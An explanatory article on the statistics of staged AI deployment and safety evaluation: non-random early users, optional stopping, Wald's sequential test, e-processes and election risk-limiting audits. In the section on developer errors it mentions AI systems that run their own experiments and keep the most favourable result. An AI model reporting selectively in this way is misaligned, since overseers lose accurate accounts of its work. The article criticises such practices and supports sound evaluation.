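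Suppose rural stations hold 60 percent of the votes and report first. The candidate won 40 percent there last time and wins 43 percent now, a swing of 3 points. The candidate won 60 percent at the urban stations last time, so the same swing would give 63 percent there. The overall forecast is 0.6 × 43 + 0.4 × 63, or 51 percent, so the candidate should win narrowly.

But the cities might have moved the other way, from 60 to 59 percent. The candidate then finishes with 49.4 percent and loses. In general, the error that remains is

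(1 − f)(d_A − d_B),

where d_A is the swing in the counted stations and d_B the swing in the uncounted ones. Here that is 0.4 × (3 − (−1)), or 1.6 points. Extrapolating the rural vote would have given an error of 6.4 points, so the correction removes three-quarters of the error and still picks the wrong winner. It no longer matters that town and country vote differently, only that they have *changed* differently, and the rural results contain no information about that.

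The Washington Post's model, developed by the data scientist Lenny Bronner and the statistician John Cherian, allows different kinds of places to swing by different amounts. An earlier version by Bronner, Johri and Bowers (2020) forecast turnout in each precinct before election night, then updated the forecasts for outstanding precincts according to how their turnout was expected to vary with that of the precincts already in. According to The Washington Post's *elex-live-model*, the later model compares results with a historical baseline, relates the difference to demographics, and uses a technique called conformal prediction to measure the uncertainty. For a 90 percent range, the method works roughly like this:

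1. For each counted county, take the difference between its votes now and its votes in the baseline election.
2. Use quantile regression to relate these differences to features such as education, income and racial composition. Ordinary regression estimates an average, whereas quantile regression estimates the level below which, say, 5 or 95 percent of similar counties should fall. Those two levels give a provisional range for each county.
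3. Check the ranges on counted counties that played no part in the regression. With 99 such counties, measure how far each result lies outside its range (a negative number if it lies inside), sort the distances, and take the 90th smallest. Widen every range by that amount at both ends.
4. For each uncounted county, add the widened range to the baseline.

The third step works even if the regression is poor. If the counties are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, then an uncounted county's distance is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90.

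Counties are not exchangeable on election night because the first results usually come from small communities with more in-person voting. Stanford News (2021) explains that Bronner and Cherian therefore had to add an assumption and calibrate their model with tallies from 2016. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) tested the same type of method without such adjustments, on counties arranged by time zone from east to west. The ranges did not maintain their target of 90 percent coverage, and the worst failures came when the count moved into a new time zone. The paper's own method responds to misses by adjusting the error rate as results come in. A forecaster can tolerate those misses, but each one might be a severe event for an AI developer.

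Another option is to give more weight to the counted counties that most resemble the uncounted one. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) does this with demographics, on the stated assumption that counties with similar demographics in 2016 will produce roughly exchangeable results in 2020. In *Election modeling in 2024*, Cherian, Bronner and Candès combined a model of how voters' preferences had shifted with one that extrapolates from how the count had progressed.

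All these methods fail if the uncounted places differ in a way that nobody has measured. For example, two suburbs might have the same incomes, education and voting history, but only one had a late campaign to sign up postal voters. If that suburb reports last, the model will predict that it will vote like the other and give a range that is wrong and too narrow. Trussler (2023), in a primer for NBC's decision desk, advises analysts to know their model's assumptions and "why they are almost certainly wrong".

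### Who uses an AI system first

Results from a staged deployment also arrive in a non-random order, which the developer has usually chosen for good reasons. Vetted partners come first because they are easy to contact if something goes wrong and are unlikely to abuse the system, since they have contracts and reputations to lose. People who want to misuse the system mostly have to wait until it opens to the public, and then need time to find its weaknesses.

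The tasks also change. A company trying a new assistant will probably start with work its staff can easily check, and hand over harder jobs as they come to trust it. Pilot partners may work in only a few industries and languages, while later users will connect the system to old software and ask it about situations nobody tested in the pilot.

Short tasks also finish before long ones. Suppose 90 percent of an agent's tasks take an hour and 10 percent take 30 days. Every task completed in the first week is short, although the long tasks will eventually account for almost 99 percent of the agent's working time. If severe events tend to happen late in long tasks, the first week's record provides almost no evidence about them.

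The bias could occasionally run the other way. Early users are often enthusiasts who push a system harder than most people will, and a pilot full of security researchers might overstate the rate of harm among the general public. As with the blue shift, a developer has to work out the direction of the bias from who is in the pilot.

Suppose partners see one severe event per 100,000 sessions. After public release, 98 percent of sessions are like theirs, but 2 percent are adversarial and fail once per 1,000 sessions. The public rate per 100,000 sessions is

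0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98,

or about three times the partner rate. In a million public sessions, the developer would expect 10 severe events and get about 30, of which 20 would come from the adversarial 2 percent.

A longer partner pilot can mislead more, as a larger count of in-person ballots can, because it narrows the confidence interval around the partner rate rather than the public rate. After 100,000 partner sessions with one severe event, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 events per 100,000 sessions, which includes the public rate. After 10 million sessions with 100 events, it runs from about 0.8 to 1.2 and excludes the public rate.

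In an election, f approaches 1 as the count proceeds, so the error shrinks to zero even if nobody corrects it. But when each stage of a deployment is much larger than the one before, f stays small, and nearly all of the difference between A and B remains as error at every gate.

### Four remedies

A developer could open a public waiting list and admit people by lottery. Those admitted would be a random sample of the list, which removes the bias just as shuffling the rounds did in Baisi. The sample would still need to be large. In the example above, 10,000 randomly chosen public sessions would include about 200 adversarial ones, but there would still be a 74 percent chance of seeing no severe event. The lottery also represents only the people who have applied so far, and some misusers will wait until the system is open to everyone.

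*Reweighting by stratum* keeps the existing pilot but weights each group's severe-event rate by its expected share of public use, as in the earlier example of programmers and students. Pollsters make similar adjustments, and Campaigns & Elections' *Forecasting with non-representative polls* reports that, when done properly, these can produce accurate forecasts even from samples that are far from random.

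Reweighting works well for languages or industries, which a developer can observe and partners may cover reasonably well, but it works badly for misuse. Suppose 20 of the partners' 100,000 sessions were adversarial. There is a 98 percent chance that none of the 20 would fail, and the reweighted estimate would then be about 1 per 100,000, close to the partner rate. If one did fail, the estimate would rise to about 101 per 100,000. With no adversarial sessions, there would be nothing to reweight. Even when there are some, users who intend harm rarely identify themselves, so it is hard to treat them as a separate stratum.

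It is usually better to seek out the hardest groups early. The developer could pay skilled attackers to run 10,000 sessions under close supervision, with no real victims at risk. At the rate in the example, they would cause about ten severe failures, which gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. If adversarial sessions make up 2 percent of public use, the public rate is then between about 1.9 and 4.7 per 100,000. Even 10 million partner sessions would miss this problem. Developers can also start some long tasks and some sessions in unfamiliar settings on the first day. Georgia's new reporting rule similarly brings forward a group of votes that analysts previously had to predict.

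This approach has two weaknesses. Hired attackers may be less persistent or inventive than real ones, and the 2 percent is a guess. The public rate would be 1.1 per 100,000 if the true share were 0.1 percent, and 10.9 if it were 10 percent.

A worst-case bound avoids guessing about the unseen group by allowing it to be as bad as possible. In an election with 60 percent of the vote counted and a candidate on 45 percent, the final share must lie between 27 and 67 percent. For a pilot that covers 1 percent of eventual use, the equivalent upper bound on the failure rate is about 99 percent, which is correct but too high to be useful. To get a useful bound, the developer has to assume some limit, for instance that no group will fail more than once per 1,000 sessions.

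With that limit, the developer can turn the question around, much as an election desk does when it works out what share the trailing candidate needs. If the partner rate is a, the worst plausible rate is h and the tolerated rate is T, the public rate stays within tolerance as long as the adversarial share is at most

(T − a) / (h − a).

If the developer tolerates 2 severe events per 100,000 sessions, adversarial use can make up at most 1/99 of sessions, or about 1 percent. The developer can look for evidence about that share, for example in the abuse records of earlier models. A lottery would help measure how the system does with ordinary users, and paid attackers would help measure the failure rate under attack. But if nothing suggests that adversarial use will stay below 1 percent, no number of clean partner sessions can justify opening the system to everyone.

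## Why does checking again and again produce false declarations?

Admitting users by lottery would remove the bias that comes from who arrives first. But even with perfectly random data, a developer can mislead itself by repeatedly checking the results and stopping when it likes them. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*, which means using the results so far to decide when to stop collecting data. An *interim look* is any check of the data at which someone could stop and declare the system safe to scale.

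### A fair coin that looks biased

Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin 1,000 times to find out whether it is biased. Each person waits until the end and declares the coin biased if either heads or tails came up at least 531 times. Chance alone produces such a lopsided result about 5 percent of the time, which is why statisticians call it "significant at the 5 percent level". About 50 of the 1,000 people will therefore make a false declaration.

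Now suppose they test the coin after every 100 tosses and stop at the first significant result. They need 60 heads or 60 tails after 100 tosses, 114 of either after 200, and so on. About 190 people will now declare a fair coin biased. Someone with 61 heads in the first 100 tosses stops before later tosses can pull the share back toward half, while someone with 55 continues and may still get a false result in one of the nine remaining tests.

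Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out how quickly this error grows in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave cancer researchers these figures for equally spaced looks at two treatments that are in fact equally good:

| Number of looks, each at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false declaration |
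|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten separate experiments would give a 40 percent chance of at least one false declaration. Ten looks at one experiment give a 19 percent chance, because each look includes all the earlier data and so the results tend to agree. Looks that are further apart share less data, so the chance of a false declaration grows faster with each look. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulated 10,000 runs of a fair coin with looks after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, and 16.5 percent of the runs ended in a false declaration.

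The error rate starts lower with very few tosses, because even five heads in a row would not be significant. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* gives a rate of 5.5 percent for ten looks at yes-or-no results, one after each new result, and 22.7 percent for 100 looks.

If you look after 100 tosses, then 10,000, then a million, multiplying by 100 each time, the old tosses make up only 1 percent of the data at each new look. Each look therefore has a nearly independent 5 percent chance of producing a false declaration. The probability of getting through k looks without one is about 0.95^k, which shrinks toward zero as k grows, so with unlimited looks a false declaration is certain.

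If a developer treats its system as unsafe until shown otherwise, repeated checking is certain to produce a false declaration eventually only when the system's true rate of severe events is exactly at the tolerated limit. If the true rate is well above the limit, the evidence against the system eventually becomes overwhelming. Most of the risk of a false declaration then comes from the early checks, when a lucky run with few severe events can still make the system look safe.

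Researchers have often analysed their data repeatedly without adjusting for the repeated analyses. Pocock reported a survey of 40 cancer trials, and in 33 of them researchers had analysed the results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 trials whose researchers answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers who add participants and test again often think they are only increasing their study's statistical power.

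Pocock also described a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma in which the results were checked five times. The newer combination's lead in response rate was 24 percentage points at the first check, 2 at the third and 18 at the fifth. The last result would have been significant in a trial with a single check, but it missed the stricter threshold that Pocock set to allow for five checks.

### Results at an early stop are exaggerated

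Optional stopping also distorts the measured size of real effects. Suppose a coin lands heads 55 percent of the time. After 100 tosses, an experimenter can declare a bias toward heads only if there are at least 60 heads, which happens about 18 percent of the time. Experimenters who stop then have seen about 62 percent heads on average, so they report a bias of 12 percentage points when the true bias is 5.

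In a pilot, the distortion makes the system look safer than it is. The bad system described earlier averages one severe event per 10,000 sessions, but if none happen to occur during the pilot, a developer that stops there will observe a rate of zero.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, measured how much stopping early exaggerates the benefits of medical treatments. They collected 91 trials that investigators had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, and matched them with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions but had not stopped early. Reviewers judged the matches without seeing the results. The team compared the trials by *relative risk*, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it.

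Relative risks in the trials stopped early were on average 0.71 times those in the other trials. If the other trials gave a relative risk of 0.8, a 20 percent reduction, the trials stopped early would give about 0.57, a 43 percent reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the trials that had not stopped early showed no significant benefit when pooled.

The gap was largest in trials with few outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks. The ratio was 0.37 in stopped trials with fewer than 200 events, 0.65 in those with 200 to 500, and 0.88 in those with more than 500. Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference. They therefore recommended rules that require a large number of events before anyone considers stopping. A pilot with one or two severe events has far fewer than even the 200 that marked the smallest group.

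Several trial statisticians rejected the analysis in letters published together as *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010). Scott Berry, Bradley Carlin and Jason Connor argued that it was circular, because each trial's results had determined its group. They compared it to moving the patients who did well into the treatment group afterwards, then finding that the treatment worked. Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes wrote that bias is a property of a procedure and cannot apply to a selected part of its results. The estimates are close to the truth when averaged over every trial run under a given rule, including those that never stop early.

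Other critics were more concerned about the patients. Susan Ellenberg, David DeMets and Thomas Fleming agreed that trials stopped early tend to overestimate benefits, but considered the bias modest and easy to correct. They saw serious ethical problems in continuing to assign patients to a clearly inferior treatment just to get a more precise estimate. Statisticians at the National Cancer Institute cited an oesophageal cancer trial that had stopped with only 90 patients. Five years later, 26 percent of those who received radiotherapy with their chemotherapy were alive, compared with none of those who received chemotherapy alone.

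In reply, Bassler and two colleagues pointed to a second comparison, of the stopped trials with all trials of the same question, including the stopped ones. The ratio was 0.85, so the exaggeration was smaller but still there.

The critics are right that 0.71 probably overstates the problem, since trials that could have stopped early but did not will tend to have weaker results. But their point about averages is little help to someone acting on a single trial that did stop early, such as a developer that expands access at the first favourable look. The developer may have held back other systems that were better than they looked, but that does not protect users of the system it released.

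### Does the reason for stopping change the evidence?

Bayesian statisticians treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them as data arrive. Many of them deny that optional stopping distorts the evidence. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963) that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation".

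Their argument follows from how Bayesians update. For the pilot,

odds that the system is bad after the data = odds before × P(data | bad) / P(data | tolerable).

A decision to stop that depends only on the data seen so far multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the result doesn't change. In the earlier example, 10,000 clean sessions reduced the probability that the system was bad from 20 percent to about 9 percent. That figure is the same whether the developer had planned to run 10,000 sessions or stopped there because the results looked good.

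In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), Peter Armitage agreed that the final probabilities do not depend on the stopping rule. Savage counted this in favour of Bayesian methods, but Armitage said his feeling "goes the other way", because he thought it mattered if someone had deliberately stopped once the data strayed far enough from a hypothesis.

The two sides offer different guarantees, because limiting the probability that an approved system is bad doesn't put the same limit on how often bad systems are approved. Suppose the developer checks after every session, with no time limit, and expands access as soon as the probability that the system is bad falls below 5 percent. If the odds that it is bad start at 1:4, they must fall to 1:19, a factor of 4.75. Every tolerable system eventually reaches that threshold, but so do about 21 percent of bad systems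 (1/4.75).

| | If 20 of 100 systems are bad | If 80 of 100 are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad systems declared safe | About 4 | About 17 |
| Tolerable systems declared safe | 80 | 20 |
| Share of declared systems that are bad | 5% | 46% |

The Bayesian guarantee concerns the bottom row. If the starting probability of 20 percent is right, 5 percent of the systems declared safe are bad, as the developer believes, however often it checks. But the guarantee is an average over the mix of systems the developer expected. If 80 percent of systems are bad, the developer still believes that each system it declares safe has a 5 percent chance of being bad, when nearly half of them are.

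Statisticians in Armitage's tradition prefer an error-rate guarantee, which limits the chance that any given bad system passes (here 21 percent), whatever share of systems is bad. It does not give the probability that a system that has passed is safe. With the ordinary significance tests in Pocock's table, the guarantee holds only if the developer fixes the number of looks at the data in advance and adjusts for them.

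Both calculations assume that a system has one of two rates, "tolerable" or "bad". A system with two severe events per 100,000 sessions, twice the tolerated rate, fits "tolerable" better than "bad", so under this rule it will always pass eventually.

de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, showed that a similar problem affects Bayesian tests in common use. They began by repeating a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. It generated 20,000 datasets with no effect and 20,000 with an effect drawn at random from the prior, the distribution of effects that the test assumes. Each run stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The reported odds were accurate. Among runs that ended at about 10 to 1 for an effect, for instance, there really were about ten with an effect for every one without.

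They then kept the usual default prior in the test but gave every dataset with an effect the same moderate effect size. With a fixed sample size, the reported odds were slightly off. With optional stopping, the reported odds were on average much higher than the true odds, so researchers would have been overconfident.

Whether that matters depends on whether anyone believes the prior. De Heide and Grünwald point out that the default prior in their example would give a new fertiliser a better than one-in-twenty chance of making corn grow at least six metres taller. They also described a bet that anyone who believed another standard prior, for the bias of a coin, should be glad to take. All the Bayesians they asked were willing to use that prior in tests, but most declined the bet. Some default priors also change with the planned sample size, so it is unclear which to use when nobody knows when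 data collection will end.

They conclude that someone who really believes the prior can stop testing whenever they like, although the results will be more sensitive to errors in the prior than with a fixed sample. This sensitivity is a serious limitation for AI developers, who have few past systems to show how often a new one is dangerous. Some Bayesian tests also limit the error rate when testers can choose when to stop, for reasons the next section explains.

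### How AI developers make the same mistake

An AI developer can repeat this error without collecting data from new users, most simply by rerunning a safety test until the system passes. If an unsafe system has a 10 percent chance of passing each time, because its answers vary from run to run, it has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten independent runs. Each rerun may look reasonable if the developer has changed something small. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) warns that minor differences in prompts or formatting can change results substantially, which makes it easy to adjust a test until it gives a good score.

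Choosing the best of several versions has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on 400 harmful requests each, and every checkpoint has a true refusal rate of 90 percent. If their scores vary independently, the best score will average nearly 93 percent by luck alone. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes this effect, known as the winner's curse, at the top of public leaderboards. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures it by choosing a checkpoint on half the test items and then scoring it on both halves. Any extra score on the half used to choose it is an estimate of how much of the apparent gain comes from the choice.

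A developer can also patch a failure and retest on the same cases. If 10 of 1,000 test prompts cause harmful answers and the patch fixes only those 10, the failure rate on the test falls from 1 percent to zero, while the rate on new prompts stays at about 1 percent. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied automated loops that pick the best of several rewrites, using the same test items for up to 20 generations. It checked the measured gains against results on 600 separate items and found that they exceeded the true gains by about as much as would be expected from random noise. Testing each patch on new cases avoids this problem.

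Finally, a developer can track many measures and report one. If a new version is no safer than the old one, each of 20 independent measures still has a 5 percent chance of showing a significant difference, and there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) points out that AI systems that run their own experiments make selective reporting easier, because they can quickly try many candidates and keep the most favourable result. For trials with several outcomes, Pocock advised giving one priority and using the rest as informal checks.

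Outsiders have trouble spotting any of these practices because a published score looks the same whether it came from the first run or the tenth. They would need to know how many runs, versions and measures the developer tried.

### Stopping for harm and stopping for safety

A developer that monitors a pilot may stop it early because the system looks dangerous or because it looks safe. Repeated checks raise the error rate in both cases. A false alarm only delays a tolerable system while the developer investigates, but a false declaration of safety exposes many more people to injuries that rollback cannot undo.

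It therefore makes sense to check for harm every day and act on fairly weak evidence, but to consider expansion only at planned gates and with much stronger evidence. Even the daily checks need some limit, because a team that gets constant false alarms may start to ignore them. According to Pocock's table, 100 checks at the ordinary 5 percent significance level will produce at least one false declaration 37 percent of the time.

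The UK AI Security Institute has built a similar asymmetry into software for ending AI evaluations early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool that stops an evaluation once its estimate is precise enough, for example when a 97 percent interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. Stopping for precision is safer than stopping at a favourable result. In nine validation runs, the tool saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned trials, and scores changed by only 0.006 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

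However, estimates of success rates near zero become precise soonest, so an evaluation of a dangerous ability could end before the model's first rare success. When the measured success rate is below 1 percent, the tool treats the interval as five times its actual width, so it keeps testing for longer. None of the nine runs had a success rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

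Lowering the bar for stopping does not make the harm estimate more accurate. Bassler and colleagues warn that early stopping can bias conclusions about harm just as much as conclusions about benefit. Suppose users report an average of four minor harms a week, and the developer withdraws the system after a week with nine. If the developer then releases a patched version that is no safer, users will probably report about four harms the next week, and the patch will appear to have cut the harm by more than half.

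## Which tests stay valid whenever one stops?

A developer that uses a test designed for repeated looks can check its pilot every day and still keep the chance of a false call below a limit it chose in advance. The three main families of such tests are Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, the planned interim looks used in medical trials, and the more recent e-processes.

Suppose a developer calls a system "unsafe" if it averages one severe event per 1,000 sessions and "safe" if it averages one per 10,000. (The session counts below would be about 100 times larger for the tolerated rate of one per 100,000 used earlier and a safe rate ten times lower.) The developer bears the burden of proof, so it tests the hypothesis that the system is unsafe. It sets its error budget α, the largest probability it accepts of declaring an unsafe system safe over the whole procedure, at 5 percent.

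### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared two hypotheses by their *likelihood ratio*. Here this is the probability of the pilot's record if the system is safe, divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. The ratio starts at 1, and the developer updates it after every session:

- A clean session multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009.
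- A severe event multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1.

The developer declares the system safe if the likelihood ratio reaches 20, declares it unsafe if the ratio falls to 1/20, and otherwise runs another session. Wald's thresholds were (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the accepted chance of declaring an unsafe system safe and β is the accepted chance of rejecting a safe one. With α and β both set to 5 percent, these thresholds are 19 and 1/19, but they hold the error rates to 5 percent only approximately. Thresholds of 20 and 1/20 guarantee that neither error rate exceeds 5 percent.

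An unbroken run of clean sessions reaches the threshold after

ln 20 / ln(0.9999/0.999) ≈ 3,330 sessions.

Each severe event divides the ratio by ten, and the system needs about 2,560 more clean sessions to make up the loss. A system therefore passes after about 5,900 sessions if it has one severe event, and after about 8,400 if it has two. If two events occur in the first 1,790 sessions, or three in the first 4,350, the developer declares the system unsafe.

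Wald and Wolfowitz proved that this test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates, whichever hypothesis is true. Even if the developer never gives up on a system, a safe one takes about 4,500 sessions on average to reach 20. A fixed-size test that passes at least 95 percent of safe systems would need about 6,300.

The proof covers only the two hypothesized rates, one severe event per 1,000 sessions and one per 10,000. If a system averages one per 2,500, the ratio has almost no tendency to rise or fall, and the test can go on for a long time. A system that averages one per 3,000 will pass more often than not, although its rate is over three times the "safe" one. Passing is therefore evidence that the rate is below one per 1,000, which is a weaker claim than that it is as low as one per 10,000.

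### Looks planned in advance

Medical researchers may wait months for each patient's outcome, and they usually send interim results to an outside board that meets only occasionally. They therefore tend to plan a few looks and set a stricter threshold for each. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare three sets of thresholds for five evenly spaced looks. The thresholds are p-values, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the treatment does nothing:

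- Pocock's method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every look.
- Peto's requires 0.001 at the first four looks and 0.05 at the last.
- O'Brien and Fleming's is extremely strict at first and relaxes to about 0.04 at the last look.

In a Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke, for example, the investigators planned to look at the results after 25, 50 and 75 percent of 690 patients had completed follow-up. At the first look, with 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, below the threshold of 0.0125, so they stopped enrolling. They had enrolled 221 patients by then, and the final estimate of the benefit was almost the same as at the first look.

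The statisticians Lan and DeMets made planned looks more flexible by letting researchers spend the error budget gradually. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives their spending functions, in which t is the share of the planned data collected so far. The function that imitates Pocock's method has spent

α ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

by time t. The one that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's has spent 2(1 − Φ(1.96/√t)) when α is 0.05, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

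Suppose the developer plans 10,000 sessions with a look after every 2,000. An unsafe system has a 1.8 percent chance of getting through 4,000 sessions without a severe event. By then the Pocock-type function has released 2.6 percent of error, so a clean system can pass, but the O'Brien–Fleming type has released only 0.2 percent, so it can't. Applying the same reasoning at each look, and carrying forward any error not yet spent, gives the largest number of severe events with which a system can pass:

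| Sessions | Pocock type: error released | Events allowed | O'Brien–Fleming type: error released | Events allowed | Wald's test: events allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.5% | Cannot pass | 0.001% | Cannot pass | Cannot pass |
| 4,000 | 2.6% | 0 | 0.2% | Cannot pass | 0 |
| 6,000 | 3.5% | 1 | 1.1% | 0 | 1 |
| 8,000 | 4.3% | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 4 | 5.0% | 4 | 2 |

A single test after 10,000 sessions would also allow four events, so in this example the earlier looks don't make the final test stricter. More than 99 percent of safe systems would pass by then under either plan, compared with about 96 percent under Wald's test with a threshold of 20. But Wald's test lets a clean system pass sooner, at 3,330 sessions instead of 4,000 or 6,000. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes the same trade-off: tests with planned looks can have more power when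 the researcher knows the schedule in advance, but they are valid only for the looks in the plan.

The dates of the looks can move a little, as long as the results don't influence them. If the developer adds a look at 7,000 sessions because the system seems to be doing well, the calculation no longer applies.

A plan can also let a developer end a hopeless pilot early. Once a fifth severe event occurs, the system cannot pass by 10,000 sessions, and stopping then does not increase the chance of a false call. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke that stopped for a similar reason, with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients enrolled.

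Researchers can also require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The protocol for a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, used Pocock-type thresholds for harm and O'Brien–Fleming-type thresholds for benefit. At the first look, an estimated harm had to be 2.37 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about once in 110 trials. An estimated benefit had to be 4.33 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance less than once in 100,000.

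### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An *e-process* is a running measure of the evidence against a hypothesis, and it stays valid whenever one stops. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) defines it as a sequence of non-negative numbers whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A stopping time is any rule for stopping that uses only the data so far.

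Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain e-processes as the wealth of someone who bets against the hypothesis. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the system is safer than one severe event per 1,000 sessions. After a clean session the money grows by 0.09 percent, and after a severe event the gambler loses nine-tenths of it. If the system really does average one severe event per 1,000 sessions, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

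0.999 × (0.9999/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1.

The gambler's wealth is Wald's likelihood ratio, so that ratio is an e-process.

Now suppose 1,000 gamblers each bet on a different unsafe system and leave if they reach $20. They bring $1,000 in total and cannot expect to take out more than that, so on average no more than 50 of them can leave with $20. This is *Ville's inequality*. If E_t is an e-process and the hypothesis is true, then

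P(E_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

With α at 0.05, the threshold 1/α is 20. Even if the developer checks the results after every session and extends the pilot or ends it early, an unsafe system has at most a 5 percent chance of ever passing. In the example, it has a 3.6 percent chance of passing at the first opportunity, after 3,330 clean sessions, and about a 1.4 percent chance of passing later.

The test also protects against systems that are worse than the hypothesis. If the true rate is p, the average multiplier is

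(1 − p) × (0.9999/0.999) + p × 0.1.

The average factor by which the gambler's money changes each session equals 1 when p is one per 1,000, and it falls as p rises, because severe events replace clean sessions. At two per 1,000 it is about 0.9991, so the gambler loses money on average and is even less likely to reach $20. Such a system has about a 0.13 percent chance of ever passing. The test stays valid if the rate varies from session to session, as long as it never drops below one per 1,000.

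The "safe" rate in the calculation only sets the bet, so a bad choice makes the test slower without making false calls more likely. For example, if a developer bet everything on there being no severe events, a clean system would pass after 2,995 sessions, but a single event would permanently reduce the evidence to zero.

The inequality also explains why some Bayesian tests limit the error rate under optional stopping. In the earlier Bayesian example, the odds moved by the likelihood ratio between two fixed rates, which is an e-process. The 21 percent of bad systems that passed is therefore Ville's limit for a threshold of 4.75. Bayesian tests that use a prior to average over many possible "unsafe" rates generally limit the error only on average across those rates. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* points out that researchers who want error control from a rule based on posterior probabilities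 have to calibrate it by simulation for each design.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) proves that every sequential test with error rate α, including those with planned looks, is equivalent to some e-process with a threshold of 1/α. It also explains that if a team keeps the running number as well as the verdict, another team can continue the work by multiplying its own e-process by the earlier result. If one pilot ends after 1,540 clean sessions with evidence of 4, a second pilot needs only a factor of 5 to reach a threshold of 20, or about 1,790 more clean sessions. The developer must include every pilot, because multiplying only the favourable results would be another form of selection.

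### Confidence sequences

A developer may want an estimate of the severe-event rate as well as a verdict. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is reliable at one sample size chosen in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with at least a 95 percent chance that they all contain the true value, so the developer can use the latest interval at any time.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to run the same test against every possible rate at once. At each moment, the interval contains every rate against which the evidence has never reached 20. If the developer keeps one per 10,000 as its bet, the upper bound after 1,000 clean sessions is about 31 per 10,000. After 3,330 it is 10 per 10,000, the "unsafe" rate, so the system passes at the same moment as before. After 10,000 clean sessions the upper bound is about 4 per 10,000. An ordinary 95 percent upper bound would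 be about 3, so being free to look at any time raises the bound by about one event per 10,000 sessions. If one of those 10,000 sessions had contained a severe event, the sequence's bound would be about 5.7 per 10,000.

### How officials audit elections

Election officials use these methods to check results after voting machines have counted the ballots. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they examine a random sample of paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) defines the *risk limit* as the maximum chance, set in advance, that the audit will fail to detect a wrong outcome. An audit works roughly as follows:

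1. Officials secure the paper ballots and prepare a manifest, a list of how many ballots are in each batch.
2. They draw ballots at random from the whole list.
3. After each ballot, they update the evidence against the hypothesis that the reported winner did not win.
4. They confirm the result if the evidence reaches 1/α.
5. If it never does, they end up counting every ballot by hand, which settles the outcome.

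Suppose the machines report a 55 to 45 win. Each sampled vote for the winner can multiply the evidence by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1, and each vote for the loser can multiply it by 0.9. If the report is right, the audit will need about 600 ballots on average, even in an election with millions of ballots. A 51 to 49 win would take about 15,000. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018) warns that if the race is very close or the reported result is wrong, officials may have to examine nearly all the ballots.

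*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) bases election audits on confidence sequences. Officials confirm the reported winner once the lower bound on the winner's vote share is above one-half. They can keep sampling after that for reassurance, or switch to a full count at any time, without increasing the risk of confirming the wrong winner.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues also explain how to audit a race with several candidates. Officials test whether each reported winner beat each reported loser, and stop only when every test has passed. They don't need a stricter threshold for each test, because if the reported result is wrong, at least one of the tests has at most an α chance of passing. A developer can do the same with several kinds of severe event. If a system must pass a separate 5 percent test for each kind, the chance of expanding a system that is unsafe in any of these respects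 is still at most 5 percent. The earlier problem with tracking 20 measures arises when a developer can pass on whichever one looks best.

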